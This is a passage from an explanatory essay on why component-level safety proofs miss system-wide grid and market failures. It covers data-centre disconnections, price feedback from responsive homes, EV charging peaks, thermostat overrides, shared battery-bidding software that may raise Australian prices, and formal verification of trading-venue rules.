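### The model nobody had to build

Engineers could have found both problems by calculation. Engineers in Germany identified the hazard in studies in 2011, before any such shutdown had taken place. ENTSO-E later built a simulation of the European grid that included each country's disconnection settings, and checked it against field measurements. DNV concludes that tests of the system would have revealed the problem, but tests of individual inverters could not have.

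For Virginia, the necessary check can be written as a specification for the whole fleet. Let $F$ be the set of line faults that planners consider credible, let $\ell_i(f)$ be 1 if site $i$ leaves after fault $f$ and 0 if it stays, and let $R$ be the largest sudden loss the grid can absorb. The requirement is

$$\sum_i P_i\,\ell_i(f) \le R \qquad \text{for every } f \in F.$$

An engineer would first find the sites that disconnect because of the fault, including its failed reconnections. They would then recalculate the voltage without those sites, add any that disconnect because it is now too high, and repeat until no more do. This calculation requires no theory of prices or human behaviour. Assume-guarantee reasoning is meant to divide this kind of problem between many owners, each proving that its own site stays connected as long as the others keep the voltage within limits.

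The engineer would lack the settings, which vary with the supplier of the backup equipment and the owner's preferences. Each owner knows only its own. In January 2025 NERC advised utilities to demand models of how large sites respond to disturbances and to study how much load a fault could remove. It also listed as unanswered questions whether such sites should have to register with it and what counted as a large load. In August 2026 the sites were still neither registered with NERC nor subject to its standards. FERC had noted in June 2026 that PJM's terms of service did not require ride-through, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026).

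The investigation of the 2024 event had explained the mechanism eighteen months before the largest event, but no one had gained a duty to prevent a repeat. A safety proof for each data centre wouldn't have created that duty. It might have made the model easier to build, because each builder would have had to write down the disconnection rule precisely, but only if someone had the right to collect those descriptions. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) reports that PJM is now also calling for accurate and continuously updated technical information from the operators of large sites.

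Both the NERC drafts and PJM's proposal apply only to sites of 50 MW or more. That is a sensible place to start, since a few large owners are easier to regulate than many small ones. But the grid responds to the total change in power, and a million 5 kW home batteries, each far below the threshold, could remove 5 GW at once.

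## Homes and cars that respond to electricity prices

Home batteries, car chargers and heat pumps change their demand on ordinary days, whereas a data centre leaves the grid only when something goes wrong. The home devices do this because their owners save money by using electricity when it is cheap. If enough devices react to the price, they change it, and then react again. Prices and demand can then swing widely even though every device works properly and stays within its own safety limits.

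### Prices in a loop

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, derived a condition under which such swings die away. In their model, a grid operator announces a new electricity price every few minutes. The operator knows what each power station charges but not how customers will react. It therefore assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price just high enough for producers to supply that amount. Customers see the price and decide how much to use. If $S(p)$ is what producers supply at price $p$ and $D(p)$ is what customers want at that price, each price follows from the one before:

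$$S(p_{t+1}) = D(p_t).$$

A price that is slightly too high makes customers use less. The operator then expects low demand and announces a low price, customers use more, and the next price is high again. Whether the swings shrink depends on two elasticities, $\varepsilon_D$ for demand and $\varepsilon_S$ for supply, which measure the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% rise cuts demand by 0.5% and raises supply by 1%, the next price will be only about 0.5% too low. The market is stable if

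$$\theta = \max_p \left|\frac{\varepsilon_D(p)}{\varepsilon_S(p)}\right| < 1,$$

which means that customers respond less strongly than producers at every price. A market that fails this test may still be stable. In one of the paper's examples, some of the demand ignores the price, $\theta$ is 2, and prices settle anyway. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore also derive more general versions of the ratio, and stability follows if any one of them stays below one.

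Supply can swing widely well before a market becomes unstable. Under continual random disturbances, the average change in supply from one interval to the next is at most $C/(1-\theta)$, where $C$ depends on the size of the disturbances. This limit is $5C$ when $\theta$ is 0.8 and $50C$ when it is 0.98, though supply in a real market could change much less.

An invented example shows how the number of homes matters. Suppose the price rises by £0.002 per MWh for each extra megawatt of demand, and each home uses 0.1 kW less for each £1 per MWh on the price. If $N$ homes respond, a £1 rise cuts demand by $0.0001N$ megawatts, and the feedback gain is

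$$g = 0.002 \times 0.0001\,N = \frac{N}{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

With four million homes, the gain is 0.8. If a shock pushes the price £10 above normal, the homes cut their demand by 4 GW and the next price is £8 below normal. They then use 3.2 GW more than usual, and the following price is £6.40 above normal. With six million homes, the gain is 1.2, so the same shock leads to a price £12 below normal, then one £14.40 above. The swings must stop growing at some point, since a home can't cut more power than it is using, but large swings would continue.

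Each home's proof holds in both cases. The battery proof, for example, covers every sequence of prices, including this one. No owner could discover the problem by studying their own house, because each home adds only one five-millionth to the gain and no home's model includes $N$.

Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated a day of five-minute prices in a market with an average demand of 4 GW. When nearly all the demand responded to the price and production costs rose steeply, volatility was 51 times as high as in the same market with unresponsive demand. In a milder case that kept 70% of the original unresponsive demand, volatility was 2.3 times as high.

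These results depend heavily on the operator knowing so little. A real operator would notice the swings and improve its forecasts. Forecasts based on a weighted average of past demand could calm small disturbances for $\theta$ up to about 3, but in the simulations they could not stabilise the market from every starting point once $\theta$ exceeded 1.05. Customers could instead tell the operator in advance how much they would use at each price, as large batteries do when they bid. The model also treats each interval separately, whereas a car that doesn't charge during an expensive hour still has to charge before morning.

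Few British households pay live electricity prices. In *Beyond Tariffs* (2025), the consultancy LCP Delta counted 2.6 million households on tariffs that vary with the time of day, but 2 million of them had older meters with a cheap night rate. A fixed night rate prevents a feedback loop between price and demand, because tonight's demand cannot change tonight's price, but it still gives many devices the same starting time.

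### Random delays for car chargers

The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* address that shared starting time by requiring a charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts or changes its power. The charger must also be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum delay must be adjustable remotely. The owner can cancel any delay, and the delay does not apply while the charger is providing a response service to the grid. The rule took effect on 30 June 2022, according to the UK Government's *Electric vehicle smart charging*, and covers private charge points sold in Great Britain.

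The delay was meant to keep the grid stable, as the law firm CMS explains in *The future is smart*. The same regulations make the delay more necessary, because they require chargers to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report by the start-up Sygensys for the grid operator, estimates that Britain may have 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035, and that demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW if just 2% of their 7 kW chargers switched on at the same moment. Sygensys considered this significantly more severe than the sudden loss of supply in August 2019, when more than a million customers lost power.

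Suppose a million 7 kW chargers are due to start at midnight. Without delays they add 7 GW at once. If each waits for a random time between 0 and $D$ seconds, with every value equally likely, the expected load after $t$ seconds is

$$L(t) = 7\,\frac{t}{D}\ \text{GW}, \qquad 0 \le t \le D.$$

Demand then rises by 0.7 GW a minute if the maximum delay is ten minutes, and by 0.23 GW a minute if it is thirty. Random variation has little effect on these rates because the fleet is so large. With a ten-minute maximum, about 1,667 chargers start each second, typically plus or minus 40.

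Like Germany's revised rule for solar panels, the delay reduces the combined effect of many devices without requiring them to communicate. It would also suit a safety proof, because an engineer could prove that each charger draws its delay correctly and independently, then use the number of chargers, if known, to calculate how steeply the fleet's demand should rise.

But the delay only makes the rise more gradual. By ten past midnight, all one million chargers are drawing 7 GW, and many will run for hours. On a single street, the forty batteries would still pull the voltage down to 198 volts, up to ten minutes later. Sygensys likewise warned that random delays soften sudden steps but that price-driven demand could still rise by several gigawatts very quickly.

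There is little evidence from actual use. In the UK Government's *Smart charging process evaluation findings report*, the suppliers of over 90% of charger models on the market in early 2023 reported that their models had the required features, apart from security features that became compulsory later. But the report described the use of random delays and off-peak defaults as "immature", and some sellers still had permission to sell non-compliant chargers.

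### A new peak at one in the morning

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, by Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), examines what happens after chargers start. They recorded charging in 96 British homes where a company scheduled each car to charge during the cheapest hours of the owner's tariff, typically between 23:30 and 05:30. They fed the data into simulations of two local networks, with 120 and 205 homes, and varied the share of homes with an electric car from 10% to 80%.

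A new peak appeared at around 01:00. When 20% to 30% of homes had an electric car, it was about as high as the traditional evening peak, and beyond 30% it was consistently higher. At its highest, it was 2.4 times the evening peak in one version of the smaller network and 4 times in the other versions tested. The 30% threshold was the same for both networks, for different transformer sizes, and for cars near to or far from the transformer. Voltage dips also deepened as the number of cars grew.

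The study simulated the strain that real charging would put on the network, so the exact threshold could differ on a street with other habits or tariffs. The timing of the peak is more informative than the threshold. The peak came about 90 minutes after the typical cheap period began, so a ten-minute random delay would have made little difference. As in the SAGEflex simulation, many homes responded to the same price signal and strained the network they shared.

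Meter readings support this. In groups of homes that all have electric cars, the overnight peak is around four times the early evening peak, with a notable spike at 00:30, according to Rowland's *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, published by the British research organisation Energy Systems Catapult. Owners typically charge at home two or three times a week, so only some of the cars charge on a given night. The peak could be even higher before a bank holiday weekend, when many more might charge on the same night.

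Britain as a whole still has room for more electricity demand at night. Demand averaged 21.7 GW between 23:30 and 05:30 in 2025, compared with 27.7 GW during the rest of the day, according to Policy Seed's *Great Britain's Day and Night Electricity Demand Gap* (2026). The difference equals about 850,000 chargers running at 7 kW. Moving charging to the night therefore still makes sense nationally, even where it would overload the network on a particular street.

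Samende and colleagues propose a payment scheme to encourage companies that schedule charging to spread it out. The local network operator would give each company a capacity limit based on past demand and current network conditions. The company would earn a fee for each kilowatt-hour it used below the limit, plus a reward for making its demand more even, and could lose some of the money if it exceeded the limit. The paper describes the design but leaves real-time operation to future work, so the scheme's effect is still unknown.

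The government may also regulate these companies directly. In slides from autumn 2025, the National Energy System Operator reported that officials were drafting licence conditions for firms that control many devices (NESO, 2025). A licence could require a charging company to consider its whole fleet, a duty that data-centre owners in Virginia did not have.

### Thermostats and the people who adjust them

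Both the price model and the charging simulations assume that devices carry out their schedules. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when people can easily change those schedules in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*. They ran two field experiments with 1,385 households in California, recruited in 2012 and 2013 at places such as malls and festivals. A randomly chosen half were offered a smart thermostat with free professional installation, and the rest kept their old one. The new thermostat followed a weekly schedule, could be adjusted from a phone, and showed users how their settings compared with those of similar households.

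About 73% of the households offered a thermostat had one installed. Those that accepted might have differed from those that declined, so the researchers essentially compared all the households that were randomly offered a thermostat with all those that were not. They then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of installation, because some of the homes offered a thermostat never got one. The data covered 18 months and included more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings.

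The forecasts in the table come from the engineering estimates that Californian energy suppliers use to justify spending on such devices. The standard errors are converted to percentages of the control group's average use.

| | Forecast change | Measured change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | −1.3% | −0.09% | 1.9% |
| Natural gas | −4.0% | +1.70% | 2.0% |

The gas forecast was almost certainly wrong for these homes, since it lies nearly three standard errors from the measured result. The evidence on electricity is weaker because, although the best estimate is close to zero, the experiments were not precise enough to rule out a saving of 1.3%. Given these results, the 10% to 23% savings on heating and cooling that manufacturers advertised look very optimistic.

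One possible reason is that people override the schedules they set. In logs from 372 homes, users programmed their thermostats, usually on the day of installation, and their average settings were at least as economical as the US Department of Energy recommends. But they overrode the schedule 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer. A phone app makes overriding easier, because users who feel cold can do it from bed.

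In northern California, households that scheduled more settings than the median used about 8% less gas than the control group. The tenth of households that most often overrode the schedule used about 32% more. Brandon and colleagues warn against treating these comparisons as cause and effect, because people chose how to use the device. Households with few overrides showed no statistically significant saving, so overrides are probably an important part of the explanation, but only part.

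The thermostats had no safety proof, and a proof would have changed the result little. Engineers might have proved that the heating always stays within the user's chosen range, but users could still have chosen a warmer setting. The engineers' mistake was to assume, when they forecast the savings, that users would keep to an efficient schedule.

Homes seem to save more electricity when users have a reason to save at a particular time. On 18 days when the electricity company asked customers to cut back, homes with the new thermostats used 4% less electricity than the control group. But they did not use significantly less during the state grid operator's hourly alerts or during the most expensive fifth of hours on the wholesale market. More than 90% of the households paid a rate that depended on how much they used rather than when, so high wholesale prices gave them no reason to respond.

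Brandon and colleagues point to more encouraging studies by Harding and Lamarche (2016) and Blonz and colleagues (2021), in which thermostats adjusted the temperature automatically when electricity prices rose under a time-of-use tariff. Home batteries may help in a similar way. In *Home batteries and time-of-use tariffs may be best combination to steer households*, Hannam (2026) reports research by the Victoria Energy Policy Centre in Australia that suggests batteries change how households respond to such tariffs.

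Car charging may be the easiest electricity use to shift to off-peak hours. About 80% of charging on a network of more than 20,000 home chargers in Australia and New Zealand takes place off-peak, according to *Smart EV charging could save Australians $600 a year* (Bacudo, 2026). The figures come from the chargers' manufacturer, Evnex, and people who buy a smart charger may be unusually keen to save. Still, the result is plausible because a car charged at 3 a.m. is as full by breakfast as one charged at 7 p.m., whereas someone who is cold in the evening wants heat straight away.

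### Why a trial finds one failure and misses the other

Unpredictable users can make a savings forecast inaccurate in a single home, so researchers can detect the problem in an ordinary trial. But price feedback appears only when many homes respond. In the hypothetical market, the 1,385 Californian households would have produced a feedback gain of about 0.0003, far too small to detect.

Even a much larger randomised trial could miss a price swing caused by the devices. Such trials compare homes that have a device with homes that do not, but if both groups buy from the same market, the price swing reaches both and the comparison cancels it out. Researchers would have to compare separate markets, or estimate how prices and demand affect each other, and then calculate the gain for the expected number of homes.

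A safety proof can cover every setting that a thermostat offers, but savings depend on which settings people choose, so a promise to save 4% has to be based on data about those choices. In Britain, NESO is collecting such data in CrowdFlex, a set of large randomised trials, to build models that predict how much households will shift their demand.

The two problems can also offset each other. Suppose users in two million of the six million invented homes override their devices and stop responding to prices. The gain falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the price swings die away. If a manufacturer then improves the automation so that those users stop overriding it, the gain returns to 1.2. Roozbehani and colleagues expected new demand-response technology and home storage to make demand more elastic, and therefore prices more volatile. A device that reliably saves its owner money in a trial may therefore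 destabilise the market more than one that people keep overriding. Grid operators also can't rely on overrides to calm prices, because many people may turn up the heating in the same hour on the first freezing evening of winter.

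## Battery bidding software in Australia's electricity market

Grid-scale batteries in eastern Australia help set the electricity price through software that sends offers to the market around the clock. Their capacity rose from 2.2 to 6.1 GW during 2025, according to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER). Home batteries and car chargers respond to a price that someone else announces, and their responses can make prices swing. Bidding software might instead keep prices above the competitive level while obeying every technical limit.

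### A price every five minutes

The market operator, AEMO, sets a price for each of five regions every five minutes. By 12:30 p.m. the day before, the owner of each power station or battery submits up to ten prices and the quantity they would supply at each. The prices then stay fixed, but the owner can move quantities between them almost until AEMO runs the market. This is called a *rebid*, and the owner must give a reason for it. AEMO accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until they meet demand, and every supplier in the region receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer.

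Suppose a region needs 8,000 MW. Offers below $100 per MWh (all prices in this section are in Australian dollars) supply 7,880 MW, a battery offers 150 MW at $110, and the next offer is a gas plant's at $160. AEMO takes 120 MW from the battery, and every seller receives $110. If the battery's owner raises the offer to $300, the gas plant supplies the 120 MW instead and every seller receives $160. Buyers pay about $33,000 more for that five-minute interval.

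### What the software does, and what could be proved about it

A battery can sell each unit of energy only once, so the lowest price worth accepting now depends on what the energy could earn later in the day. That value changes with every new forecast. The battery can also earn money by standing ready to correct the grid's frequency, which uses some of the same capacity. Autobidding software uses forecasts, readings from the battery and the owner's settings, such as appetite for risk, to calculate and submit bids. Eschenbaum (*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, 2026) thinks owners rarely override the software, because the calculation is so complex.

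The volume of bids alone makes that plausible. The AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) counts 73 million rebids in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2020. Of the 2025 rebids, 49 million were for batteries.

As with the home battery, an engineer could prove that the software never lets the stored energy fall below its minimum. If the battery holds 5 MWh above that minimum and discharges at 90% efficiency, the software may offer at most 54 MW for the next five minutes. The engineer could also prove that the software never offers more power than the grid connection can carry, always lists its ten prices in rising order, and attaches a recorded trigger to every rebid.

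The ban on misleading bids would be harder to formalise. *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, by AEMC, the commission that writes the market's rules, explains that traders may rebid on a sincerely held belief even if it is unreasonable.

No bidding software in this market is known to have a safety proof. The software used there is still closely comparable to provably safe automation, because the price effects below come from bids that the battery can deliver and the market accepts, and software with a safety proof could submit the same bids.

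### Who gains when a battery holds back

In the example, suppose the battery's energy would be worth $80 per MWh later. By raising the offer from $110 to $300, the owner gives up a profit of $30 on each of 10 MWh, or $300. This would be a mistake for an owner with nothing else to sell, but if the owner also has a coal plant producing 1,200 MW, the plant earns $5,000 more in the same five minutes. Economists call this *economic withholding*, and an owner can do it without sophisticated software or a rival's cooperation.

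The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) looked for economic withholding in New South Wales by comparing two batteries whose owners had no other power stations with five that belonged to larger portfolios. When supply was tightest, the stand-alone batteries offered 60% of their capacity below the market price, while the others offered only 35%. Victoria showed a similar difference, but it was less evident in Queensland and South Australia. The sample is small, and the difference may have an innocent explanation, since a company may keep a battery in reserve in case one of its generators breaks down. The AER plans to keep watching, and notes that economic withholding is not necessarily unlawful.

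Shared software could create the same incentive without shared ownership. Suppose the battery's owner has no coal plant, but the same supplier's software also runs 300 MW of competitors' batteries, all discharging. If the first battery holds back its 10 MWh, its owner loses $300 and the competitors earn $1,250 more. The software would sell the 10 MWh if it maximised each customer's profit separately, but would hold it back if it maximised their combined profit.

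### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Separate programs might also reach high prices through *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. People can do this without software. AEMC cites a study of petrol retailers in Perth between 2010 and 2015, which found that BP led price rises, the others learned to follow, and margins rose by up to 57%.

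In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers whose programs learned by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how profitable each price has proved in each situation. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$ and earning profit $\pi$, the program updates its entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

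Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning, $s'$ is the next situation and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future profit. Recent prices are part of the situation, so a program can learn to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price.

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that round, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn 5 for two rounds before prices recover. The seller that undercut earns 25 over the three rounds instead of 30. If future profits are discounted by a factor $\delta$ per round, keeping the price high is at least as profitable when $\delta + \delta^2 \ge 1$, which means $\delta$ of at least about 0.62. Calvano's programs sustained high prices through rewards and punishments of this kind, although nobody had instructed them to collude and they exchanged no messages.

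Researchers dispute how far this carries over to better software. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) reports that Q-learning often needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach collusion. At 288 prices a day, 300,000 rounds would take almost three years, though a supplier could train its software in a simulation first. In the paper's simulations, newer methods based on neural networks generally settled closer to competitive prices, and pairing two different methods made high prices even less likely. Other critics cited in the paper suspect that Calvano's programs stopped experimenting too soon to discover that undercutting is profitable.

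The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German fuel stations. AEMC reports the 2020 version of a study by Stephanie Assad and colleagues, which found that average margins rose by 9% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% where only two stations shared a postcode. The larger increase is consistent with tacit collusion, because two sellers can monitor and respond to each other more easily than ten can, but it doesn't show what the algorithms had learned.

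AEMC considers electricity a vulnerable market too. One company's megawatt-hour is identical to another's, new power stations take years to build, and customers barely respond to hourly changes in wholesale prices. Since the market moved from half-hourly to five-minute settlement in 2021, generators have competed in 288 settlement periods a day instead of 48. They can also see a lot of information about one another. In AEMC's illustration, every generator withholds 10% of the quantity in its first seven price bands, which raises the price for all of them while each risks only a small part of its sales.

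Fixed-price contracts reduce a generator's incentive to withhold supply. A generator that has already sold 80% of its output at a fixed price gains from a higher market price only on the other 20%. This protection weakens over time because new contracts will reflect the higher prices. AEMC also recommends encouraging customers to respond to prices, which would make withholding less profitable, as long as the response is not strong enough to cause price swings.

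*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tested whether learning programs would collude in a simulated electricity market. Each of four generators on a seven-point network had a program that learned how steeply to raise its offers above cost. The programs trained for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings, which varied in demand, differences in generating costs and whether power lines had capacity limits. Prices exceeded competitive levels by much more when the lines had limits.

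High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a generator behind a congested line can charge more without anyone's help. The researchers therefore picked three suspicious settings and applied three tests:

- They forced one program to pursue immediate profit and checked whether the others cut their offers to punish it, then returned to their old ones.
- They retrained the programs with little memory and almost no weight on future profit, which should make such punishment impossible.
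- They let each generator in turn take its most profitable step, to see whether an early gain gave way to lower profits.

Two of the three settings, both with low demand, gave results consistent with tacit collusion on every test. The third gave no such results, so its high prices probably came from network congestion. Even in the first two, removing memory stopped the punishments but did not consistently lower the offers. Congestion therefore caused at least part of the high prices, and the experiment does not show how much collusion added.

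The simulation provides limited evidence about Australian batteries because none of its four generators was a battery, and demand and costs never changed within a setting, which makes it easier to learn about rivals. During training, part of the learning system could also use joint market information, although each program later bid using its own information. This is closer to one supplier training software for several customers than to four companies learning separately.

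### One supplier, several owners

Eschenbaum's study examines the shared-software route using real bids. It covers 52 batteries over 328 trading days between April 2025 and February 2026, with about 4.1 million five-minute observations. Eschenbaum linked 42 of the batteries to 11 suppliers using company announcements, investor filings and known combinations of hardware and software. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 of them and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10, which together made up about two-thirds of the capacity with a known supplier.

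The study first examines whether batteries with the same supplier bid in similar ways. In July 2025 AEMO began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held, along with each battery's level on the previous day. The correlation in rebid timing then rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for batteries in the same region with the same supplier, but stayed near 0.04 for those in the same region with different suppliers. The correlation in offer prices barely changed for same-supplier batteries in a region (0.369 before, 0.371 after) but fell for other pairs.

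Two battery owners who use the same forecast may bid alike without colluding. To find out whose profit the bids served, Eschenbaum calculated what would have happened if a battery had offered more. A model estimated the later value of the battery's stored energy, and an open-source copy of AEMO's market program worked out the new price. The copy is accurate, with a median error of five cents per MWh.

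Let $G$ be the owner's gain from offering more and $L$ the resulting loss to other owners with the same supplier. Holding back makes sense only if

$$G - \lambda L \le 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda \ge \frac{G}{L},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that the bids place on those other owners' profits. It is 0 for a bidder who serves only the battery's owner and 1 for one who counts the others' profits equally. In the earlier example, $G$ is $300 and $L$ is $1,250, so holding back implies a weight of at least 0.24.

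Eschenbaum tested 49,481 such changes between 4 and 10 p.m., for 19 batteries using the Tesla or Fluence software. When one supplier's software ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced close to the market price, the best estimate of $\lambda$ was at least 0.75 and mostly 1. There was no sign of the effect below 30%, and too few cases above 70% involved several owners to tell.

The example suggests why a threshold might exist. If the supplier ran only 60 MW of rival batteries, their owners would gain $250 from the higher price, less than the $300 the first owner gives up. Even software that maximised combined profit would then sell. The same program could therefore be harmless with a few customers but raise prices with many.

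Eschenbaum checked several other explanations. Hidden costs, such as extra wear, could make owners reluctant to sell, but in most cases they would have to be implausibly large to explain the bids. The exception is Fluence at shares of 30% to 40%, where a hidden cost of $8 per MWh would be enough, which is below the study's benchmark of about $11. Hindsight is also an unlikely explanation, because the effect was strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of dispatch, when forecasts are good. In the most persuasive check, Eschenbaum replaced each group of same-supplier batteries with a group of similar size from other suppliers. In 500 attempts, no substitute group explained the bids as well.

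The evidence is strong for a single study, but indirect. Eschenbaum infers the objective from bids and has not seen the code. Some links between batteries and suppliers are only probable, and the data do not show whether an owner changed supplier. Fluence has told officials that its system differs fundamentally from the pricing algorithms in AEMC's paper. That may be true, but a supplier could still maximise combined profit without a learning program.

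The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, or about three cents per MWh in a market that supplies roughly 200 million MWh a year. The estimate could be too low, because the calculation changes one battery's bids at a time and leaves out six days of extremely high prices, when holding back power might have been most profitable. The cost could also increase as the battery fleet grows.

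### Prices fell anyway

Average wholesale prices fell in every region in 2025. In New South Wales they fell from $150.43 to $118.77 per MWh, and the AER attributes part of the fall to new batteries. In the second quarter of 2026, the average across the market was 47% lower than a year earlier, according to AEMO's *How Australia's energy markets are evolving*.

Batteries have also begun to compete with one another. The share of their offers to charge that were at prices below zero, meaning their owners would be paid for taking electricity, fell from 90% in early 2024 to 68% two years later. Autobidding probably helped, since it spares small owners the cost of a trading desk. In the newsletter *Bidding algorithms*, currentlyspeaking calls the story overwhelmingly positive because batteries weaken the dominance of the large generators.

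The AER found no sustained market power across the market. This is compatible with Eschenbaum's conclusion, because a price can fall by $30 and still be a few cents higher than it would have been with separate software. The legal test also covers only lasting market power, so brief episodes are not enough for the market to fail it.

The AER looks at who owns the batteries and welcomes the growing variety of owners, but Eschenbaum's figures show that many of those owners use the same software. Among batteries with a known software supplier, Fluence's software runs 63% of the capacity in New South Wales, and Tesla's runs 59% in Queensland and 57% in Victoria. A merger that gave one owner such a share would attract attention, but owners can produce the same concentration without merging if they each choose the same popular product.

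The AER does recognise the risk. It warns in its review that automation makes conduct harder to assess, and that a common supplier might treat several companies' batteries as a single block. Neoen, a battery owner, also warns in its *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) of harm to the market if enough batteries rely on the same software without proper separation between customers.

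### Who answers for an automated bid

The AER's August bulletin, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services* (2026), states that a battery's owner remains responsible for every bid, whoever wrote the software. A supplier involved in a breach may share liability for it. The AER expects owners to vet suppliers, keep the ability to check and adjust bids, and make sure that each bid reflects their own equipment and commercial aims. Software that bid to increase its customers' combined profit would not meet that last expectation.

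However, the bulletin has no legal force, and in June AER postponed its revision of the binding guideline. Competition law may not cover algorithmic collusion in this market. AEMC cites a legal scholar who argues that Australian law does not prohibit it, and no court has ruled on the question. Neoen opposed a proposal for outside certification and testing of bidding software, the process in which a safety proof would have been most useful.

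In a July 2024 working paper on the risk of algorithmic collusion, AEMC staff recommended against publishing anything that could reveal a competitor's ability to store electricity. The paper was not released until September 2025 (WattClarity, *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper 'Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion'*, 2025), two months after AEMO started publishing batteries' energy levels. Eschenbaum's results suggest that publishing these levels had benefits as well as risks. In a random sample of intervals, the share in which a battery could have earned at least a dollar more by rearranging its energy offers fell from 21.7% to 8.8%.

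### Could a proof say "does not raise prices"?

It depends on the comparison. Let $p(b, r)$ be the market price when a battery makes offer $b$ and its rivals make offers $r$. The easiest claim to prove is that the battery never makes the price higher than it would be if the battery were absent:

$$p(b, r) \le p(\text{no offer}, r) \qquad \text{for every } r.$$

In one region with fixed demand, a battery's offer to sell can never raise the price above what it would be without the battery, and proving this requires no data about rivals. The guarantee is almost useless, though, because even the battery that offered its energy at $300 meets it. The price was $160, the same as it would have been without the battery. Charging would need a separate rule, since a battery that buys electricity can raise the price for everyone.

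A more useful comparison is with a battery that offers all its available power at $v$, the later value of its stored energy:

$$p(b, r) \le p(v, r) \qquad \text{for every } r.$$

Software satisfies this if it never offers to sell for more than $v$, because lowering an offer can't raise the market price. The $300 offer now fails because $v$ was $80. But $v$ is a forecast of later prices, which depend on rivals. If every battery operator in a region forecasts $300 at seven o'clock, each can honestly refuse to sell for $110 at six, and their combined refusals may help cause the high price they forecast. To prove that $v$ is right, a verifier would need to know the rivals' stored energy, their future bids and the state of the network.

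A supplier could more easily prove that it keeps its customers separate. Let $x_i$ be one customer's private data, $x_j$ another's and $z$ the public information. The requirement is

$$b_i(x_i, x_j, z) = b_i(x_i, x_j', z) \qquad \text{for all } x_j, x_j'.$$

Changing one customer's private data must never change another customer's bid. Computer scientists already prove properties of this kind to show that programs don't leak secrets. Proving this for bidding software would provide the separation that Neoen wants without using anyone's real data. It would not rule out tacit collusion through public prices or a bidding rule that the supplier had tuned in advance to maximise its customers' combined profit. An auditor would also have to inspect how the supplier chose the rule.

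Ruling out tacit collusion would require a model of how rivals respond to a price cut, which means either seeing their programs or making a very broad assumption about them. Letting bidders see each other's programs would be dangerous because it would help them collude, but a regulator could have access instead. Eschenbaum's method can already be used to check past bids with public data. For its 2026 review, the AER also used its new powers to collect contract information from market participants for the first time.

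## Trading programs and risk limits in financial markets

Finance has the longest record of firms that each managed their own risk sensibly but were unstable as a group. Banks and funds have traded by computer program since the 1980s, and many must obey limits on how much they may borrow or lose. When prices fall, such limits often force firms to sell, which can push prices down further. Computer scientists have also proved properties of commercial rules in finance, so what they proved can be compared with what went wrong.

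### Proofs about trading venues

Passmore and Ignatovich (2017) made an early case for this work in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms*. They had developed Imandra, a programming language and verifier suited to financial software. One of their examples was the Swiss bank UBS's dark pool, a private trading venue that hides orders until they trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined UBS $14 million over unfairness in the venue's design, according to slides by Passmore (2024).

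The team turned the venue's rules, as UBS described them in a public filing, into a formal model. They then checked whether the ranking of orders was transitive:

$$A \succ B \;\text{ and }\; B \succ C \;\Rightarrow\; A \succ C,$$

where $A \succ B$ means that order $A$ goes ahead of order $B$. Without this property there is no consistent queue. The verifier found a counterexample in 0.04 seconds, which Imandra has published with the model.

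In a simplified version, three buyers offer the same price. The rules normally put the earlier order first, but between two "conditional indications" (tentative orders that the buyer must still confirm), the larger goes first. Suppose $A$ is a firm order that arrives second, $B$ is a large indication that arrives third, and $C$ is a small indication that arrives first. $A$ beats $B$ on time, $B$ beats $C$ on size, and $C$ beats $A$ on time, so who trades first could depend on which pair the software compares first. The analysis relied only on the filing, so the venue's actual software may have handled such cases properly.

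Breaches of trading rules often come from unforeseen interactions between order types, according to *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems* (2019). Proof suits this problem well because it covers every combination. Researchers have since gone beyond finding flaws. *Double Auctions* (2024) presents programs that match buyers with sellers, backed by about 450 machine-checked lemmas and theorems.

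These are real component guarantees, but they cover only the sequence in which people trade and the rules for matching their orders, so prices can still collapse on a venue that ranks every order correctly.

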